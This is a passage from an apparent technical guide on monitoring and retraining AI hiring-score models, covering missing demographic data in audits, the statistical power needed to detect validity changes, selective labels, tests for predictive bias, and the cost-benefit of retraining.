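Comparing groups requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants and gender for 52%. The usual reasons are that organisations never collected the data, people declined to answer, or the records are inconsistent (Tomar, 2025, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*). Some groups may also decline to answer more often than others.

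Suppose 800 people apply, and only half state their sex. Of these, 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women pass, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is a reassuring 0.90. The other 400 are also half men and half women, and 190 of them pass. If those 190 are 120 men and 70 women, the ratio for all applicants is 0.73. If they are 70 men and 120 women, men pass less often than women overall, and the ratio of men's pass rate to women's is 0.81. The insurer can't rule out either case by comparing people who stated their sex with people who didn't, because 47.5% of each group pass.

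Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate total adverse impact, because they could not count applicants of unknown race or analyse positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. They are right about the number of people and positions affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, depending on which applicants didn't report their race.

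In New York, the published summary of an audit must state how many people fall into an unknown category, according to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*, the city's guide to its law. An employer should also track that number over time. If successful women become more willing to state their sex, the recorded ratio will improve even though nobody's chances have changed.

Tomar recommends publishing a baseline next to each result, to show how much the result varies anyway. In tests on US census data, rerunning an audit with complete group labels and a different random seed changed which model it recommended in 54% of comparisons. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommendation in 37%, which would look more serious without that baseline. The tests kept the full labels for measuring the results, so they don't show how far missing data can distort an impact ratio. The advice still applies to hiring.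 An insurer that reports a fall in its impact ratio from 0.88 to 0.82 should also report how much the ratio moved in earlier years when nothing was known to have changed.

### What each comparison can detect

The times below are how long a call centre with 1,000 applicants a year, half of them women, would need to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change.

| Comparison | What it can detect | What it misses | How soon |
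|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with the validation sample | Slow drift and unfamiliar kinds of applicants | Changes in how characteristics relate to performance | One to two months for the shift in experience from 50/30/20 to 35/35/30 |
| Applicants with the same months last year | Sudden changes in who applies | Slow drift, and faults already present last year | One to two months for the same shift, if last year's figures cover enough applicants |
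| Current scores with past scores | Software faults, and changes in the level or spread of scores | Opposite changes in two groups, and the cause of any change | About a month for a 3-point change in the average |
| Scores of different groups | Gaps that the current cutoff hides | Whether a gap reflects a real difference in performance | About four months for a 3-point gap in averages |
| Selection rates within one job | Adverse impact in that job | Predictive bias, and unequal access to the job itself | Over nine months for 50% against 40% |
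| Overall rate split into job mix and within-job change | Whether a group's rate changed because it applied for different jobs | Why people changed jobs, or why a job's pass rate changed | About two years, one for each period |

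## How to check validity when only hired applicants' performance is known

An employer knows within weeks who applied, what they scored and who passed, but it takes far longer to learn whether the score predicted performance. Dana's first performance rating came nine months after she applied, and another supervisor might have rated her differently. The insurer will never have performance ratings for the applicants it turned down.

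Statisticians call this last difficulty the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision selected. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) lists hired applicants as one example, along with approved borrowers and patients whom doctors chose to test. Hiring is an awkward case because the decision to hire depended partly on the score that the employer now wants to check.

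### How hiring can hide a score's validity

Suppose 200 applicants pass the insurer's cutoff of 65, and half of them score 75 or more. In each half, 50 people interview poorly, 40 interview well and 10 are outstanding. The recruiter hires high scorers if they interview at least well, but hires lower scorers only if they are outstanding. The table shows the average job rating each kind of applicant would earn if hired.

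| Score | Poor interview | Good interview | Outstanding interview | Average for all 100 | Average for those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 3.3 | 3.6 (hired) | 3.9 (hired) | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| 65 to 74 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 (hired) | 3.18 | 3.60 |

If the insurer had hired all 200 applicants, the high scorers' performance ratings would have averaged 0.30 higher than the low scorers'. Among the 60 people it did hire, the difference is 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. The score is still valid, but the low scorers who were hired had to make up for their scores in the interview, so they are much better than most people with such scores. The better a recruiter is at finding these exceptions, the less useful the score will look when only hired applicants are compared.

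The insurer could avoid this mistake if it kept the interview results. Among people with outstanding interviews, high scorers still get ratings 0.30 higher.

### How many ratings a comparison needs

Even without this distortion, a change in validity takes a very large sample to detect. Analysts usually compare two correlations by converting each one to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

because the standard error of z is 1/√(N − 3), whatever the correlation. A validity of 0.30 becomes 0.3095 and a validity of 0.20 becomes 0.2027, a difference of 0.1068. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference must be 2.80 standard errors. With N ratings in each period, this gives

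N = 2 × (2.80/0.1068)² + 3 ≈ 1,380

or roughly 1,400 rated hires in each period. An insurer with 100 hires a year can detect only much larger changes:

| Ratings in each period | Years of hiring, both periods | Chance of detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 | Fall from 0.30 that it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 12% | To −0.09 |
| 500 | 10 | 39% | To 0.13 |
| 1,380 | 28 | 80% | To 0.20 |

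A yearly validity coefficient from 100 hires is almost useless for detecting a decline in the score's validity. If the insurer compares one year's hires with the next year's, it can expect to notice a decline only if validity becomes negative, meaning that hires with higher scores tend to perform worse.

The calculation also underestimates the number of ratings needed if 0.30 and 0.20 are the validities for all applicants. When scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, a cutoff of 65 reduces the standard deviation among those who pass by about 30%. The correlations among hires are then about 0.21 and 0.14, and the insurer needs about 2,700 ratings in each period. The correlations shrink less if the employer selected people on something related to the score rather than the score itself. *Corrected Formulas for Computing Sample Sizes Under Indirect Range Restriction* finds that studies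 of such employees usually need far fewer people than studies where the score itself determined who was selected.

The insurer needs only about 690 recent ratings if it can compare them with a vendor study so large that its result is practically exact, provided the employees in both samples were rated on the same criterion and hired about as selectively. The insurer could also have two supervisors rate each employee. If their ratings correlate at 0.50, averaging them would raise a coefficient of 0.30 to 0.35 and one of 0.20 to 0.23, and cut the number of employees needed from 1,380 to about 990. A second rating takes a supervisor perhaps half an hour, so this is probably the improvement that takes the least effort.

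### Combining employers or jobs

A vendor with 14 clients the size of the insurer gets 1,400 ratings a year. It should calculate the correlation within each employer and job, then average the results.

The average is useful only if the score is losing validity everywhere at about the same rate. If validity falls from 0.30 to 0.20 at one client and stays at 0.30 at the other 13, the average falls to 0.293, a change too small to notice. Pooling is therefore a good way to detect that AI-written answers have weakened a score across an industry, but it is likely to miss a loss of validity at a single insurer whose new chatbot has changed its call-centre job.

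The vendor should also follow the same clients over time. In Rothstein and colleagues' study of supervisors, true validity varied between employers with a standard deviation of about 0.08. With that much variation, the average validity for two different sets of 14 employers would typically differ by about 0.03, even if validity had not changed at any employer.

### Correcting for who got hired

An analyst can estimate validity among all applicants from the correlation among hires by reversing the range restriction formula. If hires' scores are 30% less spread out than applicants' scores, an observed correlation of 0.215 becomes 0.30. The correction is worth making when the insurer has become more or less selective, because otherwise it would mistake a change in its own hiring for a change in the score. But the correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty from a small sample, and with 100 hires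 the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.52.

The basic formula also assumes that the employer selected people on the score alone. In the interview example, the difference among hires was a fifth of its true size. The formula would not correct this, because it assumes that the prediction line among hires is correct. Other formulas allow for selection on several factors, but the analyst must know how strongly those factors relate to the score. SHL's *Guidance for the Interpretation of Validity Coefficients* acknowledges that the strength of this relationship is often unknown for existing employees.

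A newer approach gives some hires more weight than others. Suppose people with a certain work history are twice as common among today's applicants as among earlier ones, and the insurer used to hire one in five of them. Each of those earlier hires counts ten times (2 × 5) when the analyst estimates the model's error on today's applicants. Ulichney and Coston's method combines such weights with a second model that predicts the size of the errors, which makes mistakes in the weights less damaging. On intensive-care records, it estimated the true error more accurately than methods that corrected only for the missing outcomes or only for the change in population.

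The method depends on four assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded characteristics, it was a matter of chance who got hired.
- The same characteristics lead to the same performance now as before.
- The employer had some chance of hiring every kind of applicant.
- The earlier applicants included every kind of person who applies now.

The data can't test the first two assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the related point that, without further assumptions, outcomes for selected people don't determine a model's average error or its disparities between groups. The first assumption fails whenever a recruiter acts on something nobody recorded. The third fails at any employer with a strict cutoff. For example, the insurer has never hired anyone who scored 64, so it has no such employees to weight more heavily.

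Li and colleagues had a better case for weighting in their study of résumé screening, because the screeners saw little more than the résumés the researchers had. The researchers could also test whether screeners were using information missing from the data, because the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random and some screeners were much stricter than others. If strict screeners had been using such information to spot good applicants, the people they picked should have done better later, but they did not. The insurer could run the same check if it assigned applicants to recruiters at random and recorded who made each decision.

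### Advancing some applicants whatever their score

The most direct remedy is to send some low scorers to the recruiters. About 310 of the insurer's 1,000 applicants a year score below 65. If the insurer sent a random tenth of them to its recruiters, who hired them at the usual rate of about one in seven, it would gain only four or five low-scoring employees a year.

To learn anything soon, the insurer would have to reserve places for applicants below the cutoff. Suppose it gives them 20 of its 100 jobs each year, and recruiters interview everyone without seeing the scores. These applicants score about 16.5 points lower on average than those who pass, so if the score is sound, their ratings should be about 0.4 lower, which would reduce the average rating of all new staff by 0.08. After two years, the insurer would have about an 80% chance of confirming that people below the cutoff do worse,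 which no formula applied only to high scorers can establish. It still could not distinguish a validity of 0.30 from one of 0.20.

A drop of 0.08 is a small loss in a call centre, but the same experiment would be hard to justify when hiring pilots or surgeons. Hiring low scorers can also provide data for retraining.

### Criteria that arrive sooner

New call-centre staff might take a test after four weeks of training, long before their first performance rating. Training results are also often less noisy than ratings, so a smaller sample is needed. If the correlation between the hiring score and test results falls by a third, from 0.45 to 0.30, about 515 people in each period are enough to detect the drop.

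Training test results are available sooner than job performance ratings, but they may measure something different. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), which discusses training grades, supervisor ratings and job knowledge tests as criteria, argues that the meaning of a validity study depends first on whether the criterion is valid. Suppose training test results correlate with later ratings at 0.50, and the hiring score predicts ratings only through what the test measures. If the hiring score correlates with test results at 0.45, its implied validity for predicting ratings is about 0.23. If the job changes and the training course doesn't, the hiring score could continue to predict test results well while becoming worse at predicting job performance.

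Some interim criteria, such as whether a recruiter recommended the applicant, are available for more people than the insurer hires. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, include referral for further consideration among the outcomes that developers train models to predict. A recruiter's recommendation is a weak criterion for checking validity, though. Dana's recruiter saw the score of 71 before deciding, so a correlation between scores and recruiters' decisions may show only that recruiters trust the score. Li and colleagues used job offers and hires as their main outcomes. For the small group of hires with performance ratings, their models' predictions correlated more positively with those ratings than did the predictions of a model that imitated recruiters. That is encouraging, but the firm had already selected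 everyone in that group.

### Having experts rate current answers

An employer can also take a sample of this month's answers, including those of rejected applicants, and ask trained experts to score them without seeing the model's scores. This avoids the selective labels problem, since every applicant has answers to rate. The insurer would need only about 180 answers in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 0.69, the average Hirevue reports, to 0.50. The experts should also rate some old answers mixed in with the new ones. If they now disagree with the model about the old answers too, the experts' standards have probably changed, or the vendor has changed the model.

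Steady agreement between the experts and the model is good evidence against a transcription fault or a new style of answer that the model scores incorrectly. But like SHL's accuracy figures, it doesn't show that the scores predict performance. For example, when applicants use software to write their answers, the experts and the model may both give the polished text high marks.

Agreement with experts puts only loose limits on a model's validity. Suppose the experts' ratings have a validity of 0.30, and the model agrees with them at 0.69. If the model predicts performance only through what it shares with the experts, its validity is about 0.21 (0.69 × 0.30). Without that assumption, the two correlations allow any validity from −0.48 to 0.90. The extremes are unrealistic, but a vendor that reports only agreement has not shown how well its model predicts performance, which is what an employer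 most needs to know.

### Estimating performance from the scores alone

Several research groups have tried to do without outcomes. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, describe a method for models that give each case a probability. In hiring, this could be the probability that an applicant would earn a rating of 4 or more. The method would work as follows:

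1. Using past hires with ratings, the analyst adjusts the model's probabilities until they match what happened. Of the people given a 70% chance, about 70% should have earned a 4.
2. The analyst adds up the probabilities of this month's applicants who passed. If 400 passed with an average of 70%, the expected number of good performers among them is 280, and the other 120 are mistakes.
3. The analyst does the same for those who failed. If 600 failed with an average of 40%, the model has probably rejected 240 good performers and 360 others.
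4. These four numbers give the usual measures. The model is right about 640 people in 1,000, and it passes 280 of the 520 good performers, or 54%.
5. Since each applicant is like a toss of a weighted coin, the analyst can also calculate a margin of error.

The first step matters because raw probabilities are often too confident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for image models, unadjusted probabilities make a model look better than it is, and that using one adjustment for all classes can still give misleading performance estimates for the rarer ones.

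Kivimäki and colleagues tested their method on eight public datasets. On data like the training data, the average error in estimated accuracy was at most 0.4 percentage points. On data from a different population, it was between 0.05 and 6.2 points for seven datasets and 31.6 points for the eighth, where the method would have estimated an accuracy of about 90% for a model that was right 59% of the time. The model's probabilities no longer matched actual outcomes in that population. NannyML's *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)*, the documentation for software that uses the method, lists two conditions for an accurate estimate, that the probabilities match outcomes and that there are enough cases.

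A follow-up method in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for new kinds of cases. It trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones, gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, and redoes the first step with those weights. It gave better estimates than the alternatives in tests on more than 900 combinations of census datasets and models.

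Neither method is reliable under relation change. Suppose 70% of the insurer's passing applicants used to become good performers, but only 50% do once AI writes the answers. The answers look the same, so the model still predicts 70%. The estimate also stays at 70%, because the method fills in the missing outcomes using the old relation between characteristics and performance, which no longer holds.

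*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated the same blind spot using 1.37 million loans. When the researcher altered the outcomes but not the borrowers' characteristics, none of the four monitors registered a change. This was inevitable because the monitors didn't use outcomes, but it is a useful warning to anyone who buys a dashboard to track validity.

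Adjusting a performance estimate for the wrong kind of change can make it less accurate than leaving it unadjusted. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the performance of a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. When customers had really become less active, weighting old cases to resemble new ones gave an error of only 0.01 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. When a data fault had recorded half of them as inactive, the error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that performance hadn't changed. A transcription program that drops words from some applicants' answers would cause the same problem in hiring, because a muddled transcript would no longer show that the applicant had answered poorly.

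Hiring adds two problems. First, the insurer can match probabilities to outcomes only for people it hired, so its estimate for applicants who failed is a guess. Second, the changes in validity it wants to detect are small. If half of all applicants would perform well and half pass, a score with a validity of 0.30 classifies about 60% of applicants correctly, and one with a validity of 0.20 about 56%. In three of Kivimäki and colleagues' eight datasets, the error on a new population was larger than that difference.

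### Testing whether predictive bias has changed

With enough ratings, an analyst can extend the usual regression test to cover two periods:

rating = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃SG + b₄T + b₅ST + b₆GT + b₇SGT

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its score has become biased against employees over 50. S is the score minus 70, G is 1 for employees over 50, and T is 1 for the recent period. Without subtracting 70, b₂ and b₆ would describe people with a score of zero, and there are none.

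| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| b₁ | How much ratings rose with each point of score for younger employees in the first period |
| b₂ | The gap in ratings between older and younger employees who both scored 70, in the first period |
| b₃ | How much steeper the prediction line was for older employees in the first period |
| b₄ | The change over time in ratings of younger employees who scored 70 |
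| b₅ | The change over time in the steepness of the line for younger employees |
| b₆ | The change over time in the gap between older and younger employees who scored 70 |
| b₇ | The change over time in the difference in steepness |

If the ratings of employees with a score of 70 used to average 3.68 whatever their age, and now average 3.78 for younger employees and 3.90 for older ones, then b₂ is 0, b₄ is 0.10 and b₆ is 0.12. The 0.10 may mean only that supervisors have become more generous. The 0.12 means that the score has begun to under-predict older employees' performance relative to younger employees'. A negative b₅ would suggest that the score had become a worse guide for younger employees, and a negative b₅ + b₇ would suggest the same for older ones.

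The test needs more data than almost any employer has. To have an 80% chance of detecting a b₆ of 0.12, the insurer would need about 1,270 people in each age group in each period, or roughly 5,100 in all. If the line had become half as steep for older employees only, detecting the change would take more than 10,000 people. In *Statistical Power with Moderated Multiple Regression in Management Research*, Aguinis (1995) warned that tests of this kind with low statistical power lead researchers to dismiss real differences. In *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce later simulated more than three million combinations of sample size, group size, noise and range restriction, and concluded that differences in slope are likely to go undetected.

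*Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, by the same three researchers, compared about 257,000 female and 220,000 male students in 339 samples, enough to examine whether bias differs from one sample to another. Hiring has no comparable public dataset. An employer with a few hundred ratings should report b₆ with its margin of error and not describe a non-significant result as proof of fairness.

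Selective hiring can also produce a false result. Suppose the recruiter in the interview example demands an outstanding interview from applicants over 50 but only a good one from everybody else. Among people who scored 75 or more, the older hires average 3.9 and the younger ones 3.66. The test would show the score under-predicting older employees' performance by 0.24, although it predicts equally well for both groups of applicants. If a new recruiter then treated everyone alike, b₆ would be −0.24 and the score would seem to have shifted in favour of older people. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) works out the effect of training a model on such data. The more biased the manager was against a group, the more productive its hired members look, and the more people from that group the model will recommend.

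### When the ratings are biased

Like the one-period test, this one relies on fair ratings, but a constant bias does not affect it. If supervisors rate older employees 0.12 too low in both periods, b₂ will be wrong by 0.12, but the error cancels out of b₆.

The error doesn't cancel if the supervisors' bias has changed. At the call centre, many older recruits work from home. If supervisors mark down people they rarely see, b₆ will turn negative and the score will appear to over-predict older employees' performance.

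Ratings of an employee's potential are probably the riskiest to use. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Benson and others that managers wrongly judged women to have less potential. An employer can reduce the risk by asking supervisors about specific work they have observed, and by comparing their ratings with a measure the supervisors don't control. If older employees resolve as many customers' problems as younger ones but get lower ratings, the ratings are more likely to be at fault than the older employees' work. The insurer would still have to check that both groups get equally difficult calls.

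## When retraining is worth its cost

After these checks, the insurer may be fairly sure that something has changed. Retraining is usually the most expensive response, and it does not help with several kinds of change.

### The alternatives

| Response | When it fits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | Applicants have become more alike, but the prediction line is the same | The score is less useful than it was |
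| Revalidate it | The job or the applicants have changed, and nobody knows whether the score still predicts performance | The old score stays in use until the results arrive |
| Move the cutoff for everyone | The number of vacancies or the general level of scores has changed | The ranking of applicants stays the same, and the impact ratio may get worse |
| Narrow the jobs it serves | The score predicts well for one job and poorly for another | The employer needs another method for the second job |
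| Recalibrate it | The ranking is still right, but the predicted ratings are too high or too low | Validity stays the same |
| Retrain it | The questions still cover the job, but the weights are out of date | No new weights can measure a skill that the questions miss |
| Withdraw it | The score no longer predicts performance, or it harms a group and nobody can fix it soon | The replacement may be worse |

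Recalibration corrects a model's predicted probabilities without retraining the model. Suppose the model gives Dana a 70% chance of earning a rating of 4 or more, but only 55% of recent hires with that prediction have done so. Recalibration changes 70% to 55% for everyone with that prediction. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses loan data to compare full retraining with a recalibration method that leaves the ranking unchanged. An employer that always hires the 100 highest scorers would get more accurate forecasts from this method but would hire the same people.

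Employers can move a cutoff within weeks. The Uniform Guidelines, as published by the EEOC (2000), call for cutoffs that fit "normal expectations of acceptable proficiency" in the workforce. If AI help adds five points to every applicant's score, raising the cutoff from 65 to 70 restores the old standard.

The new cutoff has to apply to everyone. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans US employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban rules out recalibrating separately for men and women, even if that would make the predictions more accurate. Section 106 doesn't list age, but a separate law protects older workers.

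If the vendor's own software caused the problem, the cheapest remedy may be to restore the previous version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats this as a separate option with its own cost, alongside retraining and alerting a person. An insurer whose scores fell because of a faulty transcription program should restore the old one, because retraining on the bad transcripts would build the fault into the model's weights.

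### What a rise in validity is worth

Personnel psychologists estimate the value of a better score with a simple formula:

gain = hires × years in post × rise in validity × money value of one standard deviation of performance × mean standard score of those selected − cost

The mean standard score is how many standard deviations the selected people's average score is above the average for all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer takes the top 20%, the mean standard score is 1.40. Multiplying it by the validity coefficient gives the expected advantage in performance, and multiplying that advantage by the money value gives dollars a year.

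All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Hires in a year | 200 | 20 |
| Years in post | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in validity | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value of one standard deviation of performance | $15,000 a year | $15,000 a year |
| Mean standard score of those selected | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Gain before costs | $420,000 | $42,000 |
| Cost of retraining | $150,000 | $150,000 |
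| Net result | $270,000 gained | $108,000 lost |

Each hire is worth $2,100 over two years, so retraining pays for itself at about 72 hires. The small employer could reach that number by using the new model for four years, if the improvement lasted that long. A vendor could also spread the cost over many small clients with similar jobs.

The selection rate matters as well, because even a very good score is of little use to an employer that has to hire nearly everyone. If the large employer had to take 80% of its applicants, the mean standard score of those hired would be only 0.35 and the gain would be $105,000, less than the cost.

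How much retraining raises validity depends on why validity fell. In the earlier example where a chatbot took over routine calls, retraining brought validity back from 0.21 to 0.30, which would be worth $756,000 to the large employer. If validity fell to 0.21 only because applicants became more alike, retraining would gain nothing and still cost $150,000. It is therefore often better to spend money on finding the cause than on a new model.

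### Two numbers that can reverse the answer

The money value of performance is the most disputed part of the formula. One method is to ask supervisors what a year's work is worth from an average employee and from one who performs better than about 85% of colleagues. The difference is roughly the value of one standard deviation in performance. Another method is to take a fixed share of salary, often 40%, which gives $15,000 for a job that pays $37,500.

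Critics object that supervisors have little basis for such estimates and often disagree widely. The value of someone's work also differs from profit. A call-centre agent who settles more calls saves the insurer money only if it can then employ fewer agents or keep more customers. If the true value were $5,000 instead of $15,000, the large employer's gain would fall to $140,000, and retraining would no longer pay.

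The rise in validity is just as uncertain. For the large employer, each 0.01 rise in validity is worth $84,000, so retraining breaks even at a rise of about 0.018. Suppose the employer compares the old and new models on the same 400 rated employees, and the two scores correlate at 0.80. An estimated rise of 0.05 then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 0.01 (worth $84,000) to a gain of 0.11 (worth $924,000), before costs.

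The true rise in validity could be larger or smaller than the estimate, so uncertainty alone isn't a reason to avoid retraining. But developers usually try several versions of a model and report the one that did best, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. If there is an even chance that validity rises by 0.05 or falls by 0.02, the average rise is 0.015. That is worth $126,000, which is less than the cost of retraining.

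### What a new model costs

The computing is usually a small part of the bill. An invented breakdown of the $150,000 might look like this:

| Item | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New ratings | Experts rate recent answers, and supervisors rate recent hires | $45,000 |
| Validation | A study of whether the new score predicts performance | $50,000 |
| Bias audit | Checks of selection rates and predictive bias in each job | $20,000 |
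| Documentation | Records of what changed and why, and new notices to applicants | $15,000 |
| Linking old and new scores | Both models score the same applicants, and the employer sets a new cutoff | $20,000 |

The employer needs the last item because a score of 65 from the new model isn't equivalent to a 65 from the old one. If 69% of a group of applicants clear 65 on the old model, and 69% of the same people clear 67 on the new one, then 67 is the equivalent cutoff. Using it keeps the pass rate the same but changes who passes. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.80, about 35% of the applicants in the old model's top fifth fall outside the new model's top fifth.

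Retraining also makes cohorts of applicants harder to compare. An employer that replaces its model every year can't tell from average scores whether this year's applicants are stronger than last year's, unless it scores the new applicants with the old model too.

### Harm to applicants and legal risk

The formula counts only the employer's gains and losses. If a small employer has 20 vacancies and 5,000 applicants, a faulty model could wrongly reject hundreds of people yet cost the employer so little that the formula would not justify retraining.

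An employer could add legal risk to the formula by multiplying the chance of a lawsuit by its likely cost. A 5% chance of a $1 million claim would add $50,000 to the cost of keeping the old model. But the probability is a guess, and retraining can raise the risk as well as lower it. A new model might have worse adverse impact and would have less validity evidence to defend it.

Harm to applicants fits this formula even less well, because an applicant rejected because of a transcription fault is harmed whether or not the repair pays for itself. It is better to treat fairness and legality as conditions that every option must meet, and to use the formula only to choose among the options that meet them. If no affordable repair meets them, the employer should withdraw the score.

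The formula also ignores offers that applicants turn down. The strongest applicants often have other offers, so the people who start work may score lower than those selected. If their mean standard score were 1.0 instead of 1.40, the large employer's gain would fall from $420,000 to $300,000. The formula doesn't cover taxes, effects on colleagues, or the possibility that rival employers buy the same improved model and compete for the same people.

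### When a model learns from the people it selected

Retraining on recent hires can make a model worse, because the old model helped to choose them. If the model rates someone too highly, the employer hires that person, sees the disappointing performance and can correct the model. But the employer rejects applicants the model rates too low and never sees how they would have performed, so those errors can persist however many times the model is retrained.

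Selection can also cause a retrained model to give a useful characteristic too little weight. In the earlier interview example, a model retrained on the people hired, without their interview results, would give the characteristics behind the score only about a fifth of their proper weight. The insurer would then select applicants less accurately, and the next retraining would use data on those hires.

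Li and colleagues describe two common shortcuts that developers use to try to avoid the missing outcomes. One is to train the model to imitate recruiters' decisions, which are known for every applicant. The other is to count everyone who wasn't interviewed as someone the firm would not have hired. Both confuse whether recruiters chose an applicant with whether they should have. Li and colleagues cite research that such models tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

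### Trying less familiar applicants

A better response is to select some people partly to learn about them. Li and colleagues tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration*, the résumé study described earlier (final version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2026). They used 88,666 applications to one firm from January 2016 to April 2019. The firm rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 90% of its interviews did not lead to a hire.

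The researchers trained a model on the 2,617 people interviewed in the first two years, then ran a standard version and an exploring version on the 39,947 later applicants. The exploring version added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for people whose characteristics were rare in the model's data. Each version learned from the results of its own choices and chose as many people as the firm's recruiters had.

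| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees the firm would hire (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Interviews needed for 100 hires | 1,000 | About 310 | About 370 |
| Black and Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |

The exploring model needed about 60 more interviews per 100 hires than the standard model, but both needed far fewer than the recruiters. The hire rates behind these figures are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Among people it did interview, the exploring model also did better than the recruiters. Li and colleagues compared the top half of interviewees under each method. The firm had hired about 17% of those ranked in the top half only by the exploring model, and 6% of those ranked there only by the recruiters'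 preferences.

The exploring model's disadvantage may also have been temporary. Over the 16 months, the standard model's hire rate seemed to decline while the exploring model's held steady, and the two were equal by the end. But the estimates were too noisy to establish a difference. In theory, exploration is more useful when training data are sparse or the relation between characteristics and success is changing, so an employer with plenty of data, hiring for a stable job, would gain less from it.

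In an early draft from 2021, Li and colleagues also tested a model that was never retrained. They estimated that the firm would have hired 24% of the people this fixed model chose, compared with 35% for the retrained model and 33% for the exploring model. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 2% of the fixed model's choices and 5% of the retrained model's. The retrained model's 11-point advantage in hiring rate is among the most direct evidence that retraining can help in hiring, but it is tentative because the final version leaves out the fixed model and the other estimates changed between versions.

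Exploration also did better than a quota. When Li and colleagues made the standard model select from each group in proportion to its share of applicants, the estimated hire rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The quota forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant per round, however many strong ones there were, while the exploring model could vary the number. That flexibility also means exploration doesn't guarantee diversity. In simulations where a minority group's hiring prospects got worse, the exploring model selected far fewer applicants from that group.

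A US employer would probably have to remove race and sex from the model, since a bonus based partly on race closely resembles the score adjustments that the 1991 act bans. Without those inputs, the exploring model still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and its hire rate fell only a little. The Asian share of its choices rose from 43% to 63%, because the model no longer counted being Asian as a common characteristic and Asian applicants' varied education and work histories earned them larger bonuses.

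The study used old records, so the models could learn only about people whom recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring model chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned only from those five, so a live version would learn faster. More importantly, only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings, so both models learned from the firm's hiring decisions instead and would have copied any bias in them.

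### Retraining to narrow group differences

An employer might instead retrain its model to give groups more similar scores. Zhang and colleagues proved that this almost always creates predictive bias. They assumed unlimited training data drawn from the same population as the applicants, so collecting more data won't solve the problem.

Suppose people with equal scores under the old model perform equally well, and most minority applicants took training course A while most others took course B. The new model can't use race, so it narrows the score gap by adding 3 points for course A. Course A graduates who now score 70 would have scored 67 before. At the insurer, 3 score points correspond to about 0.07 rating points, so the new score over-predicts their performance by about that much relative to course B graduates who also score 70. Because most minority applicants took course A, the new score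 also over-predicts the performance of minority applicants as a group.

Minority applicants who took course B get no extra points and fall behind people they used to match.

Changing the training data has smaller effects than changing the scoring rule. In another experiment in the same article, Hickman and colleagues gave high-performing minority employees more weight in the training data to remove its group differences. This only slightly reduced the group differences in the model's scores and made the model slightly less accurate.

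### Research on when to retrain

Computer scientists have studied the timing of retraining on problems where outcomes are easier to get than in hiring. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat it as a series of choices. In each period, the owner either keeps the current model or pays for a new one, and tries to minimise

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

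Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose the insurer scores 1,000 applicants a year and each wrong decision costs it $500, another invented figure. Getting every decision wrong would cost $500,000 a year, so a $150,000 retraining gives an α of 0.3.

Regol and colleagues prove that the best number of retrainings over T periods is at most T − √(α/L), where L is the most that one extra period of fresh data can change the error rate. If the result is below 1, the owner should never retrain. In the earlier example, a fall in validity from 0.30 to 0.20 reduced the share of correct decisions by about 4 percentage points. If that fall took four years, L would be about 0.01. Over five years the limit is 5 − √30, which is below zero, so the insurer should keep its model. A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion, since retraining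 in the third year would save at most 3 points of error a year for three years, worth $45,000, which is less than retraining costs.

When the answer is less clear, their method uses the accuracy of past models to forecast how the current model and possible replacements will perform. It then compares cautious estimates of the total cost of retraining and of waiting. They tested it on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs. It had the lowest combined cost on all but flight delays, where an older method was slightly better.

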